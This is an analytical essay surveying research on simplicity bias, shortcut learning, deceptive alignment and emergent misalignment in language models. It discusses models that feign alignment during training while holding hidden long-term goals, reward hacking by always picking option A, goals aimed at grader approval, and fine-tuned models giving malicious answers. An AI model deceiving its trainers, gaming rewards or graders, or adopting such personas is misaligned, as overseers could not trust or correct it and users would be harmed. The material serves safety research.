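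The length of a feature's English description is as poor a guide to which feature a model will use here as it was for the maze agents. "Is the sentence longer than ten words?" is a simple question, but most of the RoBERTa models tended to use grammar instead of sentence length, even when no training sentences distinguished the two. They strongly preferred title case to grammar, although title case is no easier to describe than sentence length.

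*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) gives a theoretical account of how predicting missing words could make a robust feature easy to learn. It considers a word that often, but not always, indicates the right label. Suppose that film reviews containing "superb" are usually positive, and that the rest of the review always determines the label. A rule that covers every possible context would be very long. But a model trained to fill in missing words can estimate from the rest of the review how likely "superb" is to appear. This probability will be low if the rest of the review is hostile, even if the word is there.

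Chiang proves that a perfect estimate from the model contains at least as much information about the label as the word does. A learner can also use the estimate through a simple linear rule, and learning that rule takes no more data, up to a constant factor, than learning from the word. Pretraining has in effect compressed the long rule about contexts into one number.

In a toy version, a two-layer network had to learn from a robust feature with 500 possible values, while a spurious feature gave the right answer 96% of the time. The network took an average of 1,953 steps to become fully accurate without pretraining and 857 with it. Pretraining made little difference when the spurious feature was useless. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network and doesn't explicitly use the estimated probability. It also doesn't guarantee that a network will rely on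 the robust feature when both features are equally easy to learn.

Language models trained on the same amount of text can differ greatly in which features they prefer. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a competition to train language models on small amounts of text. The challenge uses tasks from Warstadt and colleagues, with scores that run from −100 for always choosing the surface feature to 100 for always choosing the linguistic one. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) reports that a model called ELC-BERT scored 47.2 after training on 100 million words and 29.4 after 10 million. Another entry trained on 100 million words scored 0.2. RoBERTa models needed more than a billion words to score above zero.

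### Easy to learn, short to describe and likely to be used

How easily a network learns a feature can have little to do with the length of a rule. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied how well a feature predicts the label separately from how available it is to the network. In one experiment, one feature was right 90% of the time and a second was right 85% of the time, but the second feature's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the second feature more than an ideal classifier would, and deeper networks did so even more. Multiplying a signal by 64 barely changes the length of a rule that uses it, but it probably increases the signal's effect on each step of gradient descent, as the extra layers showing the dish probably did in the maze experiments.

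The network's design also affects which feature it uses. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports experiments with pictures made from two tiles, either of which could predict the label in training. Changing only the activation function, the calculation each unit applies to its input, changed which tile the network relied on. A probe's code length combines all these influences, so we can't use it to determine how much of the effect is due to simplicity in the ordinary sense.

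A short code also does not mean that a model uses the feature. Some training methods discourage models from relying on shortcuts such as the overlap between two sentences. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used description-length probes and found that these methods made the shortcuts easier to extract from the model. This is compatible with the results of Lovering and colleagues, who measured features before fine-tuning, when a short code makes a feature easier to adopt. By the end of training, a model may represent a feature clearly to discount it.

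### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

In tests, larger models take the same kind of shortcut, but less regularly. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) returned to the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, and tested a cue based on how common the words are. Models tended to be right when the cue agreed with the correct answer, and were more often wrong when it was weak or misleading. Fine-tuning on inference data made them more sensitive to the cue, so fine-tuning can strengthen a shortcut even in a model that already has some ability to do the task properly.

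*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods of fine-tuning Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. One method trains the model to imitate good answers, and the other two use judgments about which answers are better or worse. The researchers added spurious features, such as an irrelevant date in correct answers, to either 10% or 90% of the training data. Across 162 trained models, the higher share often reduced accuracy but sometimes made no difference or improved it. The methods based on judgments did better in mathematics, while imitation did better at answering questions about documents. The researchers thought larger models might be more robust but called the evidence inconclusive.

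In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In one version of the training data, the correct answer was always option A, so a model could get every question right either by solving the problem or by picking A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

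Many of the models learned to pick A. Qwen2.5-1.5B picked it on 99% of the test questions and got about 26% right, compared with about 67% after training on shuffled answers. For Llama 3.1-8B, the corresponding accuracies were 31% and 82%. But the larger Qwen models still solved the problems, although nothing in their training penalised picking A. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1-8B is larger than one of the Qwen models that resisted the shortcut. Similarly, RoBERTa-base sometimes relied on grammar even when no training examples distinguished it from the easier feature. Neither Mishra and colleagues nor Shuieh and colleagues measured code lengths, so these experiments can't confirm that the models used the features with the shortest descriptions.

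Part of the result has a simpler explanation. "Pick A" was always correct in training, while models that tried to solve the problems sometimes made mistakes, so the shortcut was more accurate as well as easier to learn. Switching to A raises reward a lot for a model that solves 82% of the problems, but very little for one that already solves nearly all of them. The training method also works by comparing several answers to the same question, so it has hardly anything to reinforce when all of them are correct.

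The training schedule may also have favored the shortcut. The models gave only a letter in the first stage, gave the letter before their reasoning in the second, and reasoned first only in the last. In the first two stages, a model had to solve each problem without first writing out any steps, which made solving harder but left "pick A" just as easy.

Some models could still do the mathematics after learning the shortcut. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, and then answered A. In about 66% of this model's test answers, according to a language model used as a judge, the reasoning supported the correct solution but the chosen option was wrong. A stricter check, which looked for the right number at the end of the reasoning, gave a figure of 19%.

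Developers can try to counter easy features by changing the mix of training data. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes training a small model briefly and recording how quickly its error on each example falls. Developers then repeat or rephrase the hard examples, so that the main model learns easy and difficult features at more similar speeds. In the crossover formula, this increases the number of bits the difficult feature saves per example. The method wouldn't help in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, because repeating the hardest questions would only give the model more questions with A as the answer.

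### Using a feature is different from pursuing a goal

In these experiments, a feature of the input determines which kind of text the model writes. In the rating task, GPT-2 writes positive text after a high rating, or after the word "review" if it has learned the wrong rule. It doesn't act to make ratings high or to get the word into its prompts, so it can learn the wrong rule without having any preference about the world.

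The maze agents that Brown and Young trained come closer to pursuing a goal. Each training episode used a new maze, so an agent that learned to reach a red cross had to take a different route each time. The cross was the agent's destination, not just a cue for one particular response. Evidence that a language model has a goal would also have to show the model choosing different actions in different situations to reach the same result.

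Without such evidence, researchers can easily mistake a simple habit for a bad goal. Mishra and colleagues asked their models to choose between earning money by killing people (option A) and earning it through honest work (option B). Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 4% of 50 samples before the training in which A was always correct, and in 84% afterwards. When the researchers swapped the two options, the figure fell to zero. The model had carried over a preference for the letter A, and in one sample it described the option it had chosen as "morally reprehensible" in its written reasoning. This was a single question, but the swap is good evidence that the model wasn't choosing killing for its own sake.

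The experiments therefore support the description-length argument for rules that connect inputs to outputs, at least in small models. They also support part of the reply to it, since even before fine-tuning, pretraining can make an abstract feature take fewer bits to detect than a superficial one. But a probe measures only how many bits it takes to detect a concept in the input. Making a system pursue that concept as a goal may take more bits, and none of these experiments measured how many.

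## Pointing to an objective the model already understands

Since Hubinger's 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, researchers have argued about how many extra bits it takes to turn a concept into a goal, mostly by reasoning about idealised models.

In the talk, Hubinger sets aside the problem that the CoinRun agents had by assuming that developers train a model in situations so varied that every crude proxy fails in some of them. To get a perfect score, a model then has to understand exactly what the developers are scoring. Hubinger argues that three kinds of model could do this, and that nobody could tell them apart by their behaviour in training.

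He explains them with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher. Suppose God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he follows the Bible to avoid going to hell.

The three believers correspond to the three outcomes in Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper. An *internalised* model, like Jesus, has the whole objective written into its goal. A *pointing* model, like Luther, has a goal that refers to the objective in its world model. A *deceptive* model, like Pascal, follows the objective during training only to serve an unrelated long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins.

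### The length of each goal

Hubinger divides each model into a world model, an optimiser that works out how to achieve a goal, and the goal itself. Every model that gets a perfect score has to understand the world and plan well, so he assumes that the world models and optimisers are all equally long. The total is

length of model = length of world model + length of optimiser + length of goal

and the models differ only in the last term.

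The internalised model's goal must specify the full objective. The pointing model's goal needs only a reference, but the reference must lead to the right objective in every training situation. For the deceptive model, almost any goal that extends far enough into the future gives it a reason to do well in training. Hubinger's examples are goals about paperclips, stamps and gold coins. Training can therefore settle on whichever long-term goal is shortest to describe.

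He concludes that the internalised and pointing models get longer as the developers' objective gets more complex, while the deceptive model's goal stays the same length. If so, the deceptive model must be the shortest once the objective is complex enough. It must still represent what the developers want, but that information is part of its world model, and the other models need it too.

This is clearly right about the internalised model but less clearly so about the pointing model. Adding a chapter to the Bible makes it longer to copy out, but the instruction "do what the Bible says" stays the same length. In a follow-up post, *Sticky goals* (2022), Hubinger repeats that a pointer gets harder to create as the objective gets more complex, but he doesn't derive this.

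The deceptive model's goal could also have a fixed length without being short. Robert Kirk, a PhD student at University College London who commented on the talk, pointed out that a goal can be long-term only if the world model and optimiser can handle the long term. Some proxies also have no obvious long-term version. For example, "start wrapping up the task" is useful only near the end of a task.

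Counting bits also leaves out how much computation a model needs. A deceptive model has to work out that doing well in training serves its real goal, which takes extra steps that the other models can skip. Hubinger accepts that a preference for fast models would disfavour deceptive ones, but he doubts that such a preference would be practical for developers. In an experiment with translation models, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data.

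### A duckling that follows the wrong mother

Hubinger's best support for his claim about pointers is the example of a duckling that has to learn to care about its mother. A full description of its mother would take many bits. "The first thing you see" takes far fewer and usually picks out the right bird. But if a person is there when the egg hatches, the duckling follows the person.

Learning later which bird is its mother doesn't correct the duckling's mistake, because its goal still refers to the first thing it saw. A deceptive model in the duckling's place would follow its real mother as soon as it learned that its trainers reward this, because it uses everything it knows about what scores well.

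A model that learns to follow instructions could make the same kind of mistake. Its goal might point to the contents of a certain computer's memory, or to what is said by a particular person, by whoever sits in a particular chair, or by Bob, the head of the company. These are identical as long as Bob sits in the chair and types his own instructions. A pointer can therefore have its own proxies, and training can't remove them without examples that distinguish them, such as one in which somebody else sits in the chair.

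This makes the pointer longer than a single name, but perhaps not by much. If 1,000 equally short references agree in ordinary training, it takes log2(1,000), or about ten bits, to single out the right one. Ten examples could do it if each ruled out half of the remaining references. The number of rival sources also has little to do with the complexity of the objective. A thousand-page rule book is a complex objective but easy to refer to if it has one official copy, while even a simple objective like "bring Bob his coffee" is hard to refer to in an office with six Bobs. The duckling example shows that a short pointer can be wrong, but not that a correct one must get longer as the objective gets more complex.

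### Carlsmith's estimates

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, examined Hubinger's accounting in a long report, *Scheming AIs* (2023). In its section on the subject, *Simplicity arguments*, he first estimates how much of a network it takes to represent a concept like honesty. He assumes a model with a trillion parameters that uses at most 1% of them for concepts of this complexity and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. That leaves at most

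(0.01 × 1,000,000,000,000) / 10,000 = 1,000,000 parameters

for each concept, or a millionth of the model. Even if a deceptive model's goal took only one parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal would save only 999,999.

The deceptive model has to know what honesty is in order to seem honest, so, like every other model in the comparison, it already uses parameters to represent honesty in its world model. Carlsmith therefore asks how many more parameters it takes to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. He compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may be harder to understand, but for someone who understands both, it isn't obvious that pursuing wabi-sabi takes more parameters than pursuing pleasure.

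A pointer to a complex concept could be longer than a pointer to a simple one if the model kept its concepts in a numbered list, with the simplest first. Carlsmith imagines pleasure at number 15 and wabi-sabi at number 125,355. In binary, those numbers have 4 and 17 digits, so the pointer to wabi-sabi is only 13 bits longer, although the concept might take thousands more parameters to represent. He doesn't think networks really contain such a list and warns against relying on this picture.

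To bound the difference, he supposes that a model has 2^50 concepts (about a million billion), any of which could become its goal. Each concept can have its own 50-bit string, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. If the code for the developers' objective is of about average length, pointing to that objective takes at most 50 bits more than pointing to the simplest possible goal. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

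The limit depends on how the code assigns its strings, not on the objective's complexity. If every concept has a 50-bit string, all pointers are equally long and the deceptive model has no advantage. It has an advantage only if some possible goals have shorter strings. By the Kraft inequality, a one-bit string for "hydrogen" would use half the available weight, and the other concepts would need about 51 bits each. The gap would then be 50 bits, so Carlsmith's figure is close to the worst case for an average concept.

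However, the calculation assumes that the objective is a single concept in the model's list. "Follow instructions helpfully, harmlessly and honestly" involves several. If the objective needed five concepts and its rival needed one, the gap would be about 200 bits, plus the bits needed to specify how the five combine.

### Whether fifty bits is a small advantage

Under a 2^-L prior, a 50-bit advantage multiplies the odds by 2^50, or about a million billion, so even a difference of fifty parameters out of a trillion can matter.

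Which of these matters depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith is most convinced by the explanation that a simpler algorithm leaves parameters free for other uses, which raises the model's score. Fifty spare parameters would hardly affect the score of a trillion-parameter model, so on this account the advantage is tiny. Hubinger instead treats simplicity as a prior over models, where every bit counts however large the model is.

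The experiments with Boolean functions support something like the 2^-L rule in small networks. But the complexity penalty that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted shrank as networks got wider. If each extra bit divided the odds by 1.1 instead of 2, a 50-bit gap would divide them by about 117. Neither set of experiments measured the penalty on a goal inside a large model.

Carlsmith adds a reason to doubt that the penalty applies to goals at all. A preference for simplicity may help networks because the patterns they have to predict tend to be simple. A goal doesn't have to match any fact about the world, so this explanation doesn't apply to goals.

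Even under the 2^-L rule, training data can make up for a 50-bit gap if the rival goal sometimes gives the wrong output. The table applies the crossover formula to several gaps, including the million bits needed to copy a concept like honesty into the goal at one bit per parameter.

| Extra bits for the full objective | Examples needed if the proxy errs on 1% | Examples needed if the proxy errs on 0.1% | Examples needed if the proxy never errs |
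|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | about 12.4 million | about 88 million | no number is enough |
| 200 | about 2,475 | about 17,500 | no number is enough |
| 50 | about 620 | about 4,400 | no number is enough |
| 20 | about 248 | about 1,750 | no number is enough |

The reply about pointers works well against an ordinary proxy. Replacing a full copy of the objective with a 50-bit reference cuts the data needed from millions of examples to hundreds. The true numbers could be much higher, since GPT-2, when learning from rewards, needed far more distinguishing prompts than the formula predicted. But the reduction would still be large if the data needed is roughly proportional to the gap in description length.

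The deceptive model belongs in the last column because, by assumption, it never errs in training. More training data therefore can't offset even a one-bit advantage in description length. Carlsmith's argument makes that advantage smaller but doesn't show how training could overcome what remains.

Hubinger describes this situation as being "bits underwater". If the deceptive model is ahead by ten bits, developers might be able to make up the difference by other means, such as training several models and combining them. If it is ahead by 10,000, they might have to redesign training from scratch. He guesses that having a model write out its reasoning, and training on that reasoning, would gain about two bits, because a deceptive model that keeps its deception out of the written reasoning is only slightly more complex. After the talk, he said he would be surprised if the gap were as small as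 one or two bits in either direction. Carlsmith's 50 bits would be much closer to the hopeful case of ten bits than to 10,000.

### Goals that had nothing to do with training

If simplicity determines which goal a model gets, the model could end up with a strange goal unrelated to its training. Suppose "maximise hydrogen" is the shortest long-term goal for a model with a detailed understanding of physics. Training should then produce a model with that goal, even if all the training was about gold coins. *Scheming AIs* expresses doubt about such predictions. Most accounts of deceptive models instead give them goals with some connection to training, such as getting gold over the long term.

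Someone could reply that concepts which come up often in training are easier to turn into goals. Hydrogen would then lose its advantage, but so might every other unrelated goal. Carlsmith points out that the developers' objective and the reward are especially prominent in training, so they should benefit too. Training could still favour a deceptive goal that was both prominent and simple, but we could no longer assume that training can choose freely among all possible goals.

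A similar problem affects Hubinger's relative optimism about pretraining. He thinks a model trained only to predict text is less likely to become deceptive, partly because "predict the text" is such a short objective. A reader commenting on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, asks for whom the objective is short. Taken literally, the argument implies that deception is less likely when the training text is collected by a tidy rule, such as taking every page linked from a popular Reddit post, than when it is collected by a messy one. The reader finds this implausible and argues that we should measure a goal's length relative to the model's own concepts. By that measure, a goal closely tied to the reward could be as short as predicting text.

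### Whether every model already contains the pointer

Commenting on *Sticky goals*, Kirk objected that the deceptive model also needs a pointer to the developers' objective, because it can't pursue that objective unless something inside it identifies it. If the deceptive and pointing models both contain this pointer, its length cancels out in the comparison, and a complex objective is no disadvantage to the pointing model.

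Hubinger replied that the two models have the pointer in different places. A network's weights are the parameters set by training, while its activations are temporary values it calculates from each input. The deceptive model can work out from its long-term goal that it should do what the developers want, so it needs the pointer only in its activations. The pointing model needs the pointer in its weights, which are all that a description of the model has to specify.

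Kirk answered that the pointing model could use the same procedure the deceptive model uses to identify the developers' wishes, and its goal could be to do what that procedure recommends. He suggested "do what the training process incentivises" as such a goal and thought it might be about as simple as an arbitrary long-term goal. Hubinger said the deceptive model needs no special procedure, only knowledge of what the developers want, which all the models should have. Kirk then asked how a model could have this knowledge without already containing a pointer to what the developers want.

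After talking with Hubinger, Kirk accepted Hubinger's view for one extreme case, in which simplicity alone determines the result of training. The shortest world model might then contain little more than the laws of physics, with the optimiser working out everything else as the model runs. The weights would contain no concept of what the developers want that a goal could refer to, so a faithful goal would have to encode the full objective. A deceptive model could have a very simple goal and work out the right behaviour by reasoning.

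Carlsmith's estimate is about a very different model, which has many concepts in its weights. The language models in the fine-tuning experiments are closer to that model. Researchers could extract grammatical features from them using few bits before any fine-tuning, which would be very hard with a model that contained only physics and had to derive English from it. So the agreement between Kirk and Hubinger doesn't settle the question for language models.

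Kirk's suggestion is somewhat persuasive even in the extreme case. The deceptive model must infer what the developers want at some point in its reasoning, and a goal could in principle refer to that result. But the result may not appear in a fixed place in a general-purpose optimiser, so specifying where to find it could take many bits.

### Models without a separate goal

All these calculations treat the goal as a part that training could replace without changing the rest of the model. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce such a part. Networks trained as a whole for one task generally do better than networks assembled from reusable modules. An optimiser that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its actual goal, and it can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal.

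They expect training to produce many habits that depend on the situation. People may then say the model has a goal if this summarises its behaviour well. On this view, which they call goal reductionism, a goal has no description length separate from that of the behaviour it summarises.

Belrose and Pope also argue that a model can search for plans that score well on some internal measure without pursuing that measure in any general way. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to propose plans for an operation and a classifier to pick the one it rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the language model proposed a huge number of plans, the chosen plan would probably exploit some quirk of the classifier. It might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Belrose and Pope see no reason for the system to favour blackmailing the managers into cancelling all surgery,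 since the classifier learned to score ordinary medical plans.

The hospital system is a good objection to assuming that an internal measure will turn into a far-sighted goal. But it is also an example of a proxy going wrong, because a patient who needs surgery gets a very clean room instead. It therefore counts against the deceptive model more than against narrow proxies in general.

A commenter on the essay replied that training a system as a whole doesn't prevent it from developing separate parts, since evolution selects whole organisms and they are still highly modular. A co-author answered that the idea of modularity was too vague to be useful. Carlsmith argued that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour, such as buying a plane ticket to get to New York. He thinks that if AI systems plan as strategically as people do, their goals will be real enough for the argument. In another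 discussion, a reader told Belrose that AI systems could pursue goals robustly even if no strong theory of goals as separate things is true.

We can compare the description lengths of whole models without separating out their goals, but then we can't assume that everything except the goal cancels out. A deceptive model has to reason about why a high score is useful and when to stop cooperating, and Carlsmith suggests that this reasoning might need its own parameters. If it needed 50 more bits than the pointing model's reasoning, that would cancel the deceptive model's whole advantage in his estimate.

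Belrose and Pope also argue that what we know about networks counts against deception. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, but a deceptive model would have to change its behaviour drastically on noticing a subtle sign that it was no longer in training. Carlsmith replied that such evidence, if it holds up, should matter more than any argument from ignorance about what training favours.

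### Adding up many goals of the same kind

A kind of goal with many members can be likely even if each member is unlikely, so the shortest goal of each kind isn't the only one that matters. Belrose and Pope object that a similar argument would wrongly predict that networks can't generalise, because far more functions fit the training examples and fail on new ones than fit both. Yet a network trained on only 992 four-digit addition problems can solve problems it has never seen.

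Hubinger replied in the comments that we should count programs, weighted by length, and gave a version of his argument in those terms. Suppose the shortest aligned goal takes 30 bits, while a deceptive goal takes 20 bits to specify that it is long-term and at least 15 more to specify what it is about. The shortest deceptive goal then takes 35 bits and is 1/32 as likely as the aligned one. But if every way of completing the first 20 bits gives a workable long-term goal, the deceptive goals have a combined weight of 2^-20, which is 1,024 times the aligned goal's weight of 2^-30.

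The same method explains why networks don't just memorise their training data. A program that memorises has to use many bits to store individual examples. A short general rule leaves those bits free to take any value, so more programs contain the rule than memorise the data.

Belrose didn't accept that reasoning about computer programs applies to neural networks. Another reader pointed out that even if it does, the argument includes a huge number of deceptive goals but only one that isn't deceptive. A model's world model may contain many things that correlate almost perfectly with reward, and a goal aimed at any of them could score well without deception. If there were 1,024 such goals of 30 bits each, their combined weight would equal that of all the deceptive goals. Hubinger agreed that he had left these goals out of his example for simplicity.

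The reader didn't claim that these extra goals would exactly match what the developers intended. Some might still be safe enough in practice, for instance because they concern only the current task.

### The grader or the intended goal

A rich world model also shortens the descriptions of wrong goals. A model that has a concept of honesty also has concepts of what makes an answer sound honest, what flatters the user and what its grader is likely to approve. If pointing to any of these, including honesty, takes about 50 bits, description length no longer counts against the intended goal, but doesn't favour it either.

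"What the grader approves" is a particularly strong rival to the intended goal because it can fit the training data better. Suppose human graders approve the wrong answer in 1% of cases, and the model knows enough about people to predict when. A model that always gives the correct answer disagrees with the scores 1% of the time, which adds about 0.081 bits per example to the description of the data. Even if the reference to the graders is 50 bits longer than the reference to the intended goal, it gives a shorter total description after about 620 examples. After 10,000 examples, the total is about 760 bits shorter.

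As with the watermarks on the handwritten digits, more data helps the rule that the developers don't want, but only because the graders make predictable mistakes. If their mistakes were unpredictable, a model would gain nothing by trying to anticipate them. If they made no mistakes, the two goals would agree on every example, so the data couldn't favour either.

Hubinger thinks a model is unlikely to care literally about its reward. "The reward" could mean the result of a mathematical function or the state of certain transistors, and either is complicated to specify in terms of the world the model deals with. He expects a simple reference to point to something more familiar to the model, such as people. This is a reason to doubt that a model would pursue a number in a computer, but it doesn't rule out a goal like "what the people checking this will approve".

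He also assumes that training will include examples that separate such goals. For instance, developers could change the reward stored in the computer while leaving the human instructions alone, and check that the model still follows the instructions. This would penalise a model that pursues the stored number. But another program or a more careful group of people has to score these examples too, and a model's goal could refer to that scorer instead. Better graders make fewer mistakes, and each remaining mistake that the model can predict still favours seeking their approval over pursuing the intended goal.

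A short, accurate pointer helps only if training connects it to what the model does. Kirk suggested that this might happen automatically. A model may develop a better concept of the objective mainly because it is already using that concept as a target, so its knowledge and its goal would improve together. This is plausible for a CoinRun agent that learns everything from rewards, since it has little reason to represent the coin except to get to it. But a language model needs the concept of honesty to predict what both honest people and liars will write, whether or not honesty is its goal.

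## When the general goal is easier to learn than the narrow one

A language model also needs a concept of bad behaviour, because it has to predict what villains and swindlers write. Once it has that concept, the rule "behave badly" may take fewer bits to add than "give bad advice, but only about medicine". The argument about narrow proxies usually depends on the opposite assumption, that the narrow rule takes fewer bits.

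In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a hidden security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) mentions a reply that suggested self-harm to someone asking an everyday lifestyle question.

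Two solutions fit this training data equally well because all the examples are about code. In the narrow solution, the model writes insecure code and otherwise behaves as before. In the general solution, it behaves badly whatever the subject.

The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, personal finance and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

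### A concept and a concept with a condition

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity while the model processed pretraining text, so that it would pick up concepts from before the fine-tuning. Ten of its 2.1 million features were found to strongly control the misbehaviour. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which was active in all the misaligned models. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed such answers.

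Specifying a general rule by selecting one of 2.1 million features takes log2(2,100,000), or about 21 bits. A rule that applies only to medicine needs a second feature to mark the subject, which brings the total to about 42 bits, plus a few more to say how the two combine. Under a 2^-L prior, the general rule would be at least two million times as likely as the medical one. This is only an illustration, because fine-tuning adjusts parameters rather than picking features from a list.

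Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about reinforcement learning. They rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. The idea that the narrow rule is longer because it adds a condition is an inference from their claim, not part of it.

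*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compares the general and narrow solutions. Kaczér and colleagues report that the general solution requires a smaller change to the model's parameters and is more stable. The size of the change is its norm, usually the square root of the sum of the squared parameter changes. Soligo and colleagues could suppress the general misbehaviour by penalising the model's *KL divergence* from the original model, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode one model's outputs using the other's probabilities. But the general misbehaviour came back after a little more training without the penalty.

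We can convert norm and stability into description lengths by choosing a suitable code. Suppose the code is based on a bell curve of width σ, with small parameter changes more likely than large ones. A set of changes with norm r then takes r²/(2σ² ln 2) bits, plus a constant that depends on the precision. Doubling the norm quadruples the first term. A more stable solution needs less precision. If it still works when every parameter is off by twice as much, each parameter takes one bit less to specify. By both measures, the general solution is shorter in this code. The conversion is again an inference, and a different code could give a different answer.

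The general solution can also be short in the literal sense that it takes few numbers to write down. Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that a *rank-1* change, which alters a matrix of parameters using only two lists of numbers, is enough to cause emergent misalignment, even in a model with half a billion parameters. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, such a change takes 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. This puts an upper limit on the length of the general solution but gives no information about the length of the narrow one.

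If the general solution is easier to reach, ordinary changes to the training procedure shouldn't be enough to avoid it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the learning rate rose and fell. They looked for pairs of runs in which one both fitted the training data better and behaved better elsewhere. On tests with at least 200 questions, the largest such advantage was between 1.5 and about 4 points out of 100. The better a run fitted the bad advice, the worse the model generally behaved on other subjects. The experiment covered one model and one dataset, so it shows that training doesn't easily reach a narrow solution but doesn't rule one out.

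### What it takes to get the narrow solution

A small amount of the right data is enough to produce a narrow solution. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 bad answers in each of four fields, then repeated the training with 5% more data, all of it good answers to ordinary requests. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to new questions from the training field.

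| Field of the bad answers | General questions, bad answers only | Same field, bad answers only | General questions, with 5% good answers | Same field, with 5% good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 19.8 | 51.7 | 1.5 | 52.4 |
| Law | 25.3 | 22.7 | 0.8 | 21.7 |
| Security | 26.3 | 16.8 | 1.3 | 18.2 |
| Code | 4.0 | 51.6 | 0.3 | 52.8 |

The models trained with the extra data still behaved about as badly in their own field, but they almost never misbehaved elsewhere. Each figure comes from a single run, though the pattern is the same in all four fields and a larger Qwen model gave similar results.

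The crossover formula explains why so little data was enough. Five per cent of 5,400 is 270 examples, or one in 21 of the enlarged set. If we treat each answer as a single choice between good and bad, "behave badly everywhere" is wrong on all 270. A calibrated version of that rule uses an extra H(1/21), or about 0.276 bits, per example, which is about 1,570 bits over the whole set. The narrow rule therefore gives the shorter total as long as its condition takes fewer than 1,570 bits. A language model should need far fewer than that to tell a medical question from other requests. Without the 270 examples, the general rule uses no extra bits, so adding even a one-bit condition would make the total longer.

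To select the good answers, Kaczér and colleagues measured how much worse several deliberately misaligned models predicted each one than an aligned model did, and kept those with the largest relative gap. In the formula's terms, these are the examples on which the general rule needs the most extra bits relative to the number the aligned model needs. The researchers also removed refusals, which had made the trained models less coherent. In the medical case, the same number of randomly chosen good answers left general misbehaviour at 4.4%, about three times the rate with the selected answers.

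A KL penalty was less selective. It reduced general misbehaviour after the medical training to 1.6%, but it also reduced bad medical answers from 51.7% to 35.8%. The penalty applies to any departure from the original model, including the changes the training is meant to produce. In a separate test that swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, a model trained with the penalty failed to learn the new meanings at all.

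### Doubts about a single concept of bad behaviour

After the medical training, about four in five answers to general questions weren't misaligned. Zhang and colleagues also found large differences between questions, with average harmlessness scores ranging from 73 to 99 out of 100. If the models had simply adopted the goal "behave badly", they should have behaved badly everywhere. The results look more like a mixture of old and new behaviour than the replacement of one rule by another.

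Some of the damage may come from forgetting, since fine-tuning on anything can weaken what a model learned in safety training. Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment even after training on the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions from Stack Overflow, though the most down-voted answers had a larger effect. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got similar results with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

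Another possibility is *persona-model collapse*. Pretraining gives a model many characters to play, and fine-tuning may blur the differences between them as well as moving the model towards a nastier one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that the internal activity of a model trained on insecure code varied along fewer directions than that of the original model or of one trained on secure code. If the model can no longer keep its characters distinct, bad behaviour could spread even if training does not favour short rules.

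The measurements are sensitive to details such as response length and the choice of judge. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from emergent misalignment after only a few good examples, but most of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the responses in the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the rate of misalignment changed substantially when different judges scored the same outputs, and notes that the reason for the broad spread is still contested. The difference between 20% and 1.5% in the medical experiment is probably too large to be a judging error, since the same judge scored both models, but small differences between methods deserve little weight.

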